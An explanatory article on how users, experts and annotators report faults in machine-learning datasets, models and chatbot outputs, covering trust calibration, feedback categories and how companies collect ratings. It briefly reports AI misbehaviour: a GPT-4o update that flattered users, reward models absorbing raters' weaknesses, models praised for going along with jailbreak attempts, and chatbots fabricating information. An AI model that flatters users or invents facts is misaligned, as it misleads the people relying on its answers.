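# How people report untrustworthy machine-learning data, models and outputs, and how the reports are used

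## What is being judged, by whom, and where the judgement can go

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such software filters email, helps read medical images, ranks job applicants and holds conversations, and all of it makes mistakes. People who use it or are affected by its decisions sometimes notice those mistakes before the developers do. Feedback is anything these people say or do that conveys a judgement about data, a model or an output, such as writing a complaint or abandoning a conversation. A report is recorded feedback that something is wrong, and it must be able to reach someone who can act on it. Developers use reports to correct datasets, retrain models and repair the surrounding software, though many reports lead to nothing.

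### How a model is made

Suppose a weather office in a warm city wants software that predicts whether it will snow tomorrow. The office collects records of past days, which make up the training data. Each record holds a few measurements, called features, such as temperature and humidity, and an answer, called the label, which is "snow" or "no snow". The model is a formula that turns a day's features into a probability of snow. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, such as the weight given to temperature. The model is a classifier because it sorts days into categories. An output is what the finished model produces for a new day.

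To find good parameters in training, the office needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave snow a probability of 0.9 and snow fell, the loss is about 0.11. If it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. An algorithm runs through the training data repeatedly, each time shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. This procedure never tests whether the labels are true. If a clerk wrote "snow" against the wrong dates, training will fit those mistakes as well as the correct labels.

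A chatbot has the same ingredients on a far larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes the stages. Developers first collect and filter text from across the internet. They then pre-train a neural network, a layered model whose parameters are usually called weights, on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The next word of each passage serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand, and the network learns its own features. The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet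 gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

Developers turn this model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. They show it instructions with good replies. They also collect people's preferences between replies, train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its scores to train the chatbot further. A reward model can pick up the raters' weaknesses as well as their standards, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Lambert describes this use of preferences as now only one part of the process, alongside methods such as rewarding answers that a program can verify.

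Finally, developers build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Its users see only the final output.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws this distinction and adds that trust usually concerns a particular task. A nurse may trust a chatbot to shorten a letter but distrust it on drug doses. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never considered a system neither trusts nor distrusts it. Philosophers mostly write about trust in people, and many hold that real trust leaves one open to betrayal, not just the disappointment of relying on an alarm clock that breaks. Research on automation uses a less demanding notion of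 trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines trust in AI as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions in uncertain situations.

A person's trust can fail to match a system's trustworthiness in two ways. Overtrust is confidence that the system does not deserve, and it exposes people to preventable harm. Undertrust is rejecting a safe and reliable system, which denies people its benefits and, in medicine, can itself cause harm. Calibrated trust matches the system's actual abilities and limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) calls the corresponding behaviours misuse, which is relying too much, and disuse, which is relying too little. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a stricter condition from older work on industrial automation, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes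 it. If a person believes an accurate chatbot because it sounds confident, their trust is unwarranted under this condition, and they would presumably keep believing the chatbot if it became less accurate.

Experiments suggest that many people are in this position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21%. Without that information, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. The researchers deliberately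 used hard questions, on which an earlier group of students had averaged 47% when choosing between two options. Participants therefore had little knowledge to check the advice against, as is usual for someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

Experts also make mistakes about when to trust AI, both rejecting correct suggestions and accepting wrong ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. In one phase, a team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then chose a final answer. Teams passed up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When one agent agreed with the team's wrong first answer, the rate of passing up a correct suggestion rose to 64.5%. In another phase, where the first to buzz in answers,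 players could mute an agent. One agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muted agents still made suggestions in the discussion phase, so a team that distrusted an agent's buzzing could still use its knowledge.

Distrust may not show in behaviour. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and poor mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes the common practice of measuring trust by how often users follow a system's advice, which can miss this kind of distrust. A company that reads steady use as satisfaction can miss it too.

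### Data, models and outputs

People can distrust a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and posted more than 2,900 faces on Kaggle, Google's site for public datasets. Half carried the label "autistic" and half did not. Researchers then trained networks to tell the two groups apart. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, pointed out in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* that nobody can confirm any of the labels without identifying each child. Her objection also applies to the models, because even a perfect score on held-back photographs would show only that a network reproduces Piosenka's sorting.

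A model can also be right for the wrong reason. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, the photographs of non-autistic children came from across the internet, so a network might score well by picking up differences between kinds of website. No one has shown that this happened. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has a textbook example that fits the snow office. A model makes 36,524 daily predictions over a century and answers "no" every time, while the event occurs on 25 days. Its accuracy is 36,499 ÷ 36,524, or 99.93%, but it misses all 25 days when the event occurs. A user who looks at one day's output will almost always find it correct, and only someone who examines the whole record or the formula can see the fault.

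Most people see only a model's outputs, and a false output can be the first visible sign of a much earlier fault. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is meaningless. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, probably because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The researchers also gave language models snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, whereas the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

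Snoswell and colleagues identified CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source by comparing what was public about each model's training data. The evidence is indirect, because developers such as OpenAI do not publish exact details of their data. Still, it shows how a scanning error could go unnoticed in millions of gigabytes of text and later appear in a model's fluent output. A keyword filter would remove the phrase from future training data, but it would also remove every article that explains the mistake.

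Bad outputs can have causes other than the data and the weights. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Anthropic's Claude models in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers. A user can be right that an answer is bad and have no way to know which part of the system caused it.

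### Who judges

End users see outputs and know what they were trying to do. People whom a system affects may never see an output. The faces of the children in Piosenka's photographs became training data whether or not the children had used any software, and researchers doubt that their families consented. Domain experts have knowledge that the developers lack. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in print after reviewers and editors at several journals had let it through. Annotators, the workers who label data or compare a model's answers, judge at the developer's request, and their judgements go directly into training. Auditors compare a system, or work that depends on it, with a standard. Springer Nature's research integrity staff did this when they searched the company's publications for other uses of the autism photographs.

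These groups also give different kinds of feedback. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) notes that end users tend to describe behaviour they do or do not want, regulators point to rules, and experts offer background knowledge. An engineer then has to turn each of these into a concrete change, which can be difficult.

The response to a report depends on the reporter's standing as well as their knowledge. A Kaggle user raised the same concerns about the autism photographs in a comment under the dataset, and Piosenka replied that the user was "way off base". The 38 retractions came only after a computer scientist, Guillaume Cabanac, alerted Springer Nature to a suspicious paper and the publisher opened its own investigation.

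### The path from judgement to change

Before a judgement can change a system, a person has to notice the fault and express the objection, and somebody has to record it. Someone else must combine it with other reports, act on the result and check that the action worked. The people who complained should also hear what happened. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives Anthropic's account of how this whole sequence happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant.

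On March 4 Anthropic reduced how much its assistant reasoned by default before answering, and users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. On March 26 a bug began deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like evidence of a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Engineers had undone all three changes by April 20, without retraining the model. To check the instruction about length, they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company said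 that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the repairs possible.

A judgement can stop at any point along this path. The participants whom Jones and colleagues left without correct answers often had nothing to notice. Students who distrust a chatbot but keep using it may never express that distrust anywhere it would be collected. Recording also matters because engineers may not otherwise see the conversation. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A public record can also serve people outside the company. For example, the microscopy phrase is recorded as *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

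Combining reports is hard when a fault is rare. One of the 2025 bugs at first affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model. Reports began in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

A fault may go unfixed even after it is confirmed. For *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) questioned 34 practitioners, who put user feedback among their most common ways of discovering problems. Half said they had not fixed the issue after finding it. The researchers tabulated twelve practitioners' answers about obstacles. Seven blamed the time a fix would take, six expected a fix to make the system perform worse, and none said that nobody knew how to solve the problem. The sample is small and came through the researchers' own contacts, but the answers suggest that time and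 performance were bigger obstacles than not knowing how to fix the problem.

Barker and colleagues divide the ways of acting on a report into changes to the model, such as new data, a different loss or edited parameters, and changes to its surroundings, such as the interface, the documentation or the rules on where people may use it. Their proposed log records each update considered, the reason for choosing it and its effect on the system's measured performance. The last entry is needed to check whether the update worked, as the history of the autism photographs shows. Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appear to be copies on Kaggle. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter had asked Google and Piosenka about them.

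The last step often comes late. Anthropic published its full explanation of the Claude Code problems around April 23, about seven weeks after the first of the three changes. By then, several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some described the company's earlier responses as gaslighting (Fortune, 2026).

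## What people say when they distrust an output, a model or a dataset

A complaint that Claude Code seemed less intelligent gave Anthropic's engineers little to look for. Other objections are more specific, and may supply the right answer, name the word that caused a classifier's error or identify a dataset row that contains a false value. Objections depend partly on what people can see, so they take different forms for a chatbot's answer, a classifier's prediction and a dataset.

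### Objections to a chatbot's answer

Explicit feedback is feedback that people give on purpose through a channel made for it, such as a rating button. In a chat, people also reveal their judgement in the next message they type. This is implicit feedback, because someone has to infer the judgement from ordinary use. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort such messages into five categories. Suppose a user asks for Sunday trains from Lyon to Turin and the chatbot gives the weekday timetable. The user might respond in any of these ways:

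- rephrase the request: "Which trains leave Lyon for Turin this Sunday?"
- say that the answer is wrong without correcting it: "That's incorrect."
- say that it is wrong and correct it: "No, the 7:40 only runs on weekdays."
- ask for clarification: "Are you sure that one runs on Sundays?"
- praise the answer, perhaps because the mistake went unnoticed: "Thank you!"

The first four count as negative feedback, but a request for clarification is milder because it suggests that the answer was on the right track.

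To see how common each category was, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of them contained feedback. The researcher counted 101 instances: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 objections with a correction, 13 objections without a correction and 9 cases of praise. The researchers think praise is rare because correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit. Users can also let mistakes pass. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the answers were good.

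Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first, in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly came to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which makes allowance for luck:

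κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.70. The researchers obtained a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 when they also had to choose the category, so even people who have studied the same guidelines sometimes disagree about what a user meant.

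In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These rates probably overstate how often people distrust an answer. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback, and some conversations may be long because the user keeps asking for changes. The categories are also broad. Asking the chatbot to label a chart's vertical axis counts as negative feedback, though the user may not doubt the chart's data.

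Users rarely praised a model in either collection, and not always for a good answer. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 random requests from each collection. They used a program called the Perspective API to rate how toxic each request was, and the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. Many LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (coax it past its safety training) and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise also had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were grateful for good answers to hard questions. A developer who treats all praise as approval would therefore reward models for going along with inappropriate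 requests as well as for giving good answers.

Reading conversations by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to find the feedback, but the models can miss most of it. Given whole conversations and an improved prompt, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had labelled as feedback, up from 27.0% with the 2024 study's prompt. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% were really feedback. It found 69.2% when it was given only a request, the answer and the user's next message, but in that test the last message was always feedback. Newer models may be more accurate, but the toxicity comparison depended on this kind of automatic detection, so its small differences are less certain. The researchers also trained models on the feedback, with mixed results.

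### Which replies help

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied a far larger sample, 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic labeled each conversation using Clio, a tool that runs on a language model, and gave the Stanford researchers only statistics about groups of similar conversations. The researchers looked for friction, which they define as anything in a conversation that hinders or slows the user's progress. This category is wider than distrust and includes, for example, a web link that Claude could not open.

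Friction arose in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of it, nearly always by leaving out information the model needed. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user asked, and less often (8.3%) because it fabricated information. In the remaining 42.0%, the user's request was incomplete, the model misinterpreted it, and the problems compounded each other. A user who objects to an answer may therefore be objecting partly to how the model interpreted a vague question.

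Users took steps to deal with the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half, they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied missing material, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. Others pressed the model to drop a refusal, complained vaguely and left the model to work out the problem, or changed the subject.

The researchers also recorded whether the friction was productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning. It was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording worked less well, with 19.8% of cases unproductive when users changed only the language of a request and 40.4% when they removed an image and tried again. Unlike a correction, which tells the model what it got wrong, a reworded request often contains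 no new information.

People who can challenge a chatbot's reasoning probably know more about the subject and might have done well anyway, so these figures do not show that challenging it causes better results. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers tested each labelling instruction on ten WildChat conversations. A Claude model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until all the labels matched. Since they used the same conversations for the revisions and the final check, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. The counts also leave out people who gave up and started a new chat.

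Many users cannot give the kind of correction that seems to work best. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compares what people tell chatbots with standards from education research, under which good feedback is specific enough to act on. The users' feedback often lacked that detail. One participant said explaining why a response is wrong "is hard", and three others raised the same difficulty.

### Distrust and preference

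A user may correct an answer to state a preference, without distrusting the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Their earlier scheme classifies this as an objection with a correction, the same category it uses when a user points out that a train doesn't run on Sundays. But the first recipe may have been good, and a chatbot trained on this correction might start giving vegan recipes to people who had not asked for them.

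The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to separate the two kinds of case by labelling whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to every future user who asked the same question. It labelled 47.9% as feedback that should. A person who checked 165 of these labels agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. By this measure, about half of the negative feedback in the sample gives little evidence about whether the answer would be wrong for anyone else.

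The test depends on the original request as well as the complaint. If the user had asked for a vegan recipe and received one with cheese, the same complaint would report a real fault, because the model had ignored an instruction. The test can also reject feedback that is about trust. A patient who says that a suggested drug is dangerous with their other medication may be describing a serious mistake, even though the answer would be safe for most people. If the patient mentioned the medication only afterwards, the lesson for the developer is to have the chatbot ask about other medicines first, rather than stop suggesting the drug.

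### Objections to a classifier's reasons

Most systems that sort email or transactions let people say only that a prediction is wrong or what it should have been. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues studied what people would say if they could also see the reasons for a prediction (*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, 2007). The study used 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Thirteen students with no background in computer science received the emails on paper, each with a predicted folder and an explanation, and could write on them or comment aloud however they liked.

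The researchers used two learning algorithms. Ripper learns rules, such as putting every message from a certain recruiter in Resume. Naive Bayes, in the form they describe, gives each folder k a score:

score(k) = Σⱼ wⱼₖ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the email contains word j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼₖ is the weight of word j for folder k. The algorithm chooses the folder with the highest score. Participants saw the rule that Ripper had applied, the words that had counted most for and against the folder in Naive Bayes, or the earlier email that most supported the choice.

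The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Of these, 53% were about which words the classifier should consider. One student, for example, proposed "changes" and "policy" as signs of Enron News. Another 12% were about weights, such as making "payroll" count for more than "year". In 10%, students wanted the classifier to read the text differently, by treating forms of the same word as one, and in 5% they wanted it to combine features, such as a first and last name. The least common suggestions (4%) involved relations that the text of a single email does not show. One student thought a reply should go in the same folder as the message it answered, and another wanted a message in Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it.

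The type of explanation influenced what people suggested. Lists of words prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and comparisons with an earlier email prompted 63% of those about combinations. Explanations could also mislead people. One participant complained that "points" was the only keyword, but the classifier had used every word in the message. The explanation had shown only the words that carried the most weight in both emails, so it needed fixing, though the classifier may not have.

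The researchers estimated that the two algorithms could use 27% of the suggestions without major changes, and another 24% if someone supplied common-sense knowledge about which words belong to which topics. Suggestions about relations were much harder to use, because the classifiers looked at one email at a time and had no information about anyone's job.

Participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the emails, correctly on 22% and wrongly on 6%, judged by how the employee had filed them. That standard was doubtful because the participants and the classifier both disagreed with the employee on another 22% of the emails, and the employee may have misfiled some messages.

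Detailed suggestions can even make a classifier less accurate. In a follow-up experiment reported in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) turned the students' suggestions about words and weights into constraints on Naive Bayes, removing rejected words and forcing the weights of recommended words to be positive. They compared this version with one that learned only from the corrected folders, testing both on 371 emails from two of the folders. On average, the constrained version was 5% less accurate when the suggestions came from lists of words, and about 3% less accurate when they came from comparisons with earlier emails. The students' reasons were often sensible, but many had recommended obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. Others had commented on too few words to change its decisions,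 and some constraints pushed the other weights to worse values.

### Objections to a whole model

People who download a model and build software around it can judge its behaviour over many outputs. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The largest group of comments, 137, concerned access and licences, and 121 concerned trouble running a model. Fewer were about trust, with 53 on the quality of what a model generated, 36 on bugs and errors, 12 on benchmarks and 4 on bias or moderation. Some users reported that they could not reproduce a model's published benchmark results, which casts doubt on the developer's claims as well as on the model.

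The small number of comments about bias is weak evidence that the models were fair. The people who comment on Hugging Face are mostly trying to make a model work, and the researchers left out models whose discussions were mainly political. Someone rejected for a job because of a biased model would be unlikely to know which model the employer used, let alone find its page there.

### Objections to a dataset

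Data users can often point to the exact row or file that is wrong. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can find problems that users or maintainers had reported on eight dataset platforms. Of its 221 cases, 197 involved the data and 83 the documentation, with some involving both. Wrong values appeared in 71 cases, missing values in 15, and ethical or legal risks in 10. In one case, the dataset was described as having 194 stories but the file contained 190. The researchers favoured problems that a maintainer had responded to and checked the others themselves, so the collection probably underrepresents objections that are harder to prove, such as a claim that the data leave out a group of people.

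A dataset can lose some of a group's judgements without anyone complaining. For *D3CODE* (2024), annotators rated how offensive texts were and could answer "I don't understand". Similar projects often discard such answers or never record them. Women gave this answer for 5% of texts on average and men for 3%, and people aged 50 or over gave it slightly more often than younger people, so discarding these answers removes slightly more of women's and older people's responses. The answers may also be useful, for example by showing that a text needs more context before anyone can judge it.

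Annotators also object to their instructions. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) draws on interviews about software that interprets sensor data. One participant described annotators who did not understand the purpose of their work and often said they could do it better "if we knew what this was supposed to train for". Another said that requirements pass through several people and reach the annotators incomplete or altered. If only the individual labels were corrected, the same instructions would keep producing inconsistent ones.

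Some datasets stay in use long after someone has corrected them. The German Credit dataset, which classifies a bank's customers as good or bad credit risks, dates from 1994. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), a researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but the original has remained popular in machine-learning research. A user who objects that such data are wrong or out of date may be repeating a complaint that someone has already addressed in another version.

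People can object to the use of data without consent even when the data are accurate. The families of the children in the autism photographs could object to the use of the photographs even if every label were right. Owners often respond to such criticism by withdrawing the dataset, but copies may survive. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier study that found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, after its withdrawal. The 2023 investigation found four such projects in December 2022.

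The table below lists the repairs that each objection makes possible. A statement of the expected result is especially useful because engineers can turn it into a formal complaint and trace it to the training data.

| Object judged | What people say | What repair it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | It is wrong, with no correction | Mark the answer as bad; someone else must find the right one |
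| Chatbot's answer | It is wrong, and this is the right answer | Check the correction, then use it as a training example or a test for later versions |
| Chatbot's answer | The same request in other words, or a request for clarification | Compare the first answer with the next one, or have the chatbot ask a question before it answers |
| Chatbot's answer | It is fine, but I wanted something else | Remember the preference for that user; leave the answer unchanged for others |
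| Classifier's prediction | It relied on the wrong word or gave it too much weight | Remove the word or limit its weight, then check accuracy |
| Classifier's prediction | It ignored who sent the message or what it replied to | Add new information to the input, which may require a redesign |
| Whole model | It has got worse, or its published results cannot be reproduced | Rerun the tests, compare versions and undo recent changes |
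| Dataset | A value or label is wrong | Correct the record and retrain the models that used it |
| Dataset | It leaves out a group or is out of date | Collect new data and tell users which version to use |
| Dataset | The people in it never agreed | Remove their data or withdraw the dataset, and look for copies and models that used it |
| Labelling instructions | They are unclear, or their purpose is unknown | Rewrite them, explain the purpose and label the affected examples again |

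## How feedback is collected, and what asking for it does to trust

The feedback channel determines how much of a user's objection reaches the developer and how much work it takes to send. A user who knows why an answer is wrong may still send only a thumbs-down. Many users never send any feedback, so the feedback developers receive can be misleading about how often a system fails. Some experiments also suggest that correcting a model lowers people's opinion of it.

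### Buttons, lists, text, edits and logs

The simplest explicit channel is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each press records a rating for that answer, so developers can count ratings and compare versions of a model. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for designers of AI products, favours a two-way choice because the options are unambiguous and "meh" gives developers little to act on. However, the buttons don't record the reason for a rating. If a chatbot gives the weekday trains from Lyon to Turin to someone who asked about Sunday, a thumbs-down looks the same as one for a correct timetable in an ugly layout. Users can flag an answer to report something more serious, such as illegal content, but a flag has the same weakness unless they can add details.

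Choosing from a list of reasons takes the user another tap or two. Developers can then count complaints by type without reading them, but only for the types they thought to list. Google PAIR recommends options that do not overlap and together cover every case, which is difficult for chatbots. For example, an invented drug dose is both inaccurate and unsafe, and a user who can pick only one reason has to leave out the other.

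Free-text comments can give the reason for the feedback, the right answer and the circumstances, but they take the most effort to write. Some participants in *Feedback by Design* struggled to explain what was wrong. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. While 76.0% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and 62.9% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, only 29.0% had written a comment.

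Users can also edit an output or override it, for example by moving an email to another folder. An edit shows where the fault was and what the person wanted instead, so it can serve as a training example. It doesn't show why the person made the change, and someone may shorten an accurate paragraph because it was too long. Editing also makes the user do part of the system's job. Choosing between two answers is easier, but it shows only which one the user preferred, and both may be wrong.

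Logging behaviour, such as whether people accept or reject a recommendation, collects feedback without extra effort from them. Microsoft's *Pattern 15D*, a design recommendation, suggests reusing ratings and reactions that people already post publicly, so that ordinary use improves a system. It also warns that someone who likes a post may not want more posts like it. In Google PAIR's example, a viewer wants more videos about parenthood, but the model infers that they want more videos by the same creator. Logs are at least as ambiguous about trust, since a person who copies a chatbot's answer may be about to use it or check it. Google PAIR advises developers to look at behaviour over a longer period and to give ambiguous signals less influence. People may also not know that a company is recording their behaviour as feedback, so Google PAIR's guide tells designers to ask permission first and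 let users opt out.

### What happens to a rated conversation

The main chatbots combine several of these channels. In ChatGPT, a user can press the thumbs-down, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, shared links and other content. Its staff may respond by filtering out websites that ChatGPT should not rely on. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes buttons for rating a response good or bad, after which the user can add a reason, comment and attachments. Gemini has separate routes for general problems and legal complaints. Microsoft's Copilot opens a pane when the user presses either thumb and asks what they liked or what went wrong.

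Pressing one of these buttons can send much more than a rating. Anthropic stores the entire conversation when someone rates one of Claude's answers, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Google also attaches the conversation to the feedback, along with any files in it and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. Engineers need this context to investigate a complaint, but the user may have meant to complain about only one sentence.

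Opting out of training often does not cover rated conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT users can opt out of training on their chats, but that if they later rate an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation. In May 2025 xAI (2025) likewise told users of its chatbot Grok that it might train on feedback they gave after opting out. Anthropic asks users of its consumer plans whether it may train on their chats and separately reserves the right to train on feedback, but it does not state which rule applies when someone who has refused rates an answer. Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, but it treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from them as permission to do so.

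Gemini users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity, after which Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models. If a user then submits feedback, Google collects the previous 24 hours of chats as context, not just the conversation the user rated, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who complains about a recipe in the evening could therefore also send Google that morning's conversation about a medical symptom. Trained reviewers read the material, and Google can use it to develop its models. Google can keep reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years, also without the user's identity.

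Some products collect less data. In the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot, Microsoft records only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down until the user presses "Submit". It then collects the request and the response, and asks permission before taking the chat history or files. Users can see their past feedback, but at work the employer's IT administrator can see it too, with the user's name attached, so an employee might hesitate to report a bad answer to a question about sick leave or a grievance.

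Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going, and Anthropic's *Data usage* says that only their rating is recorded. A second question asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. Anthropic uploads the transcript only if the user agrees, keeps it for up to six months and cannot use it for training. Users can therefore give an opinion without handing over their code, but a rating alone would have done little to help Anthropic distinguish the three faults behind the complaints of spring 2026.

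### Brief ratings and wider objections

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's controls limit the kind of objections people make, as well as their length. They draw on the theory of affordances, which concerns the actions an object makes possible for particular people. In the version they use, a design can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. ChatGPT demanded that people use it before rating it. Its buttons encouraged quick ratings of single answers and discouraged groups of users from discussing a problem and responding together. It refused to let people revise a rating after learning more. They could still complain on social media or in forums, but only about a fifth of the respondents had shared feedback anywhere else.

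This leaves little room for some of the most serious objections. A translator who thinks a company should not sell a chatbot for use in asylum interviews cannot express that view by rating individual translations. People who never see an output, such as rejected job applicants, have nothing to rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to hold continuing discussions with different groups of the public about what language models are for, and to pay for the staff and institutions this would require. They doubt that better feedback buttons would be enough, because users who comment on outputs still have no say in the system's purposes.

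Their survey offers some support. It asked the 152 people who had written comments for their main reason, and concern about social or ethical matters was the least common of the listed answers. Only 11.2% reported a follow-up from OpenAI. But the survey does not establish that the interface caused people to focus on performance, because it had no comparison group with a different interface. Users who get a broken answer may care most about getting it fixed. The researchers also recruited through AI forums and screened some participants for having given feedback, so more than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Data from Meta indicate that such reactions are rare among ordinary users.

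The rarity of feedback is also the best argument for making it easy to give. Google PAIR advises designers to keep requests few and easy to dismiss, because a product is seldom the focus of its users' lives. A long form would probably collect more detailed objections from fewer people, most of them unusually patient or angry. Even short ratings can help to correct a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu themselves note that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback about false answers, together with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

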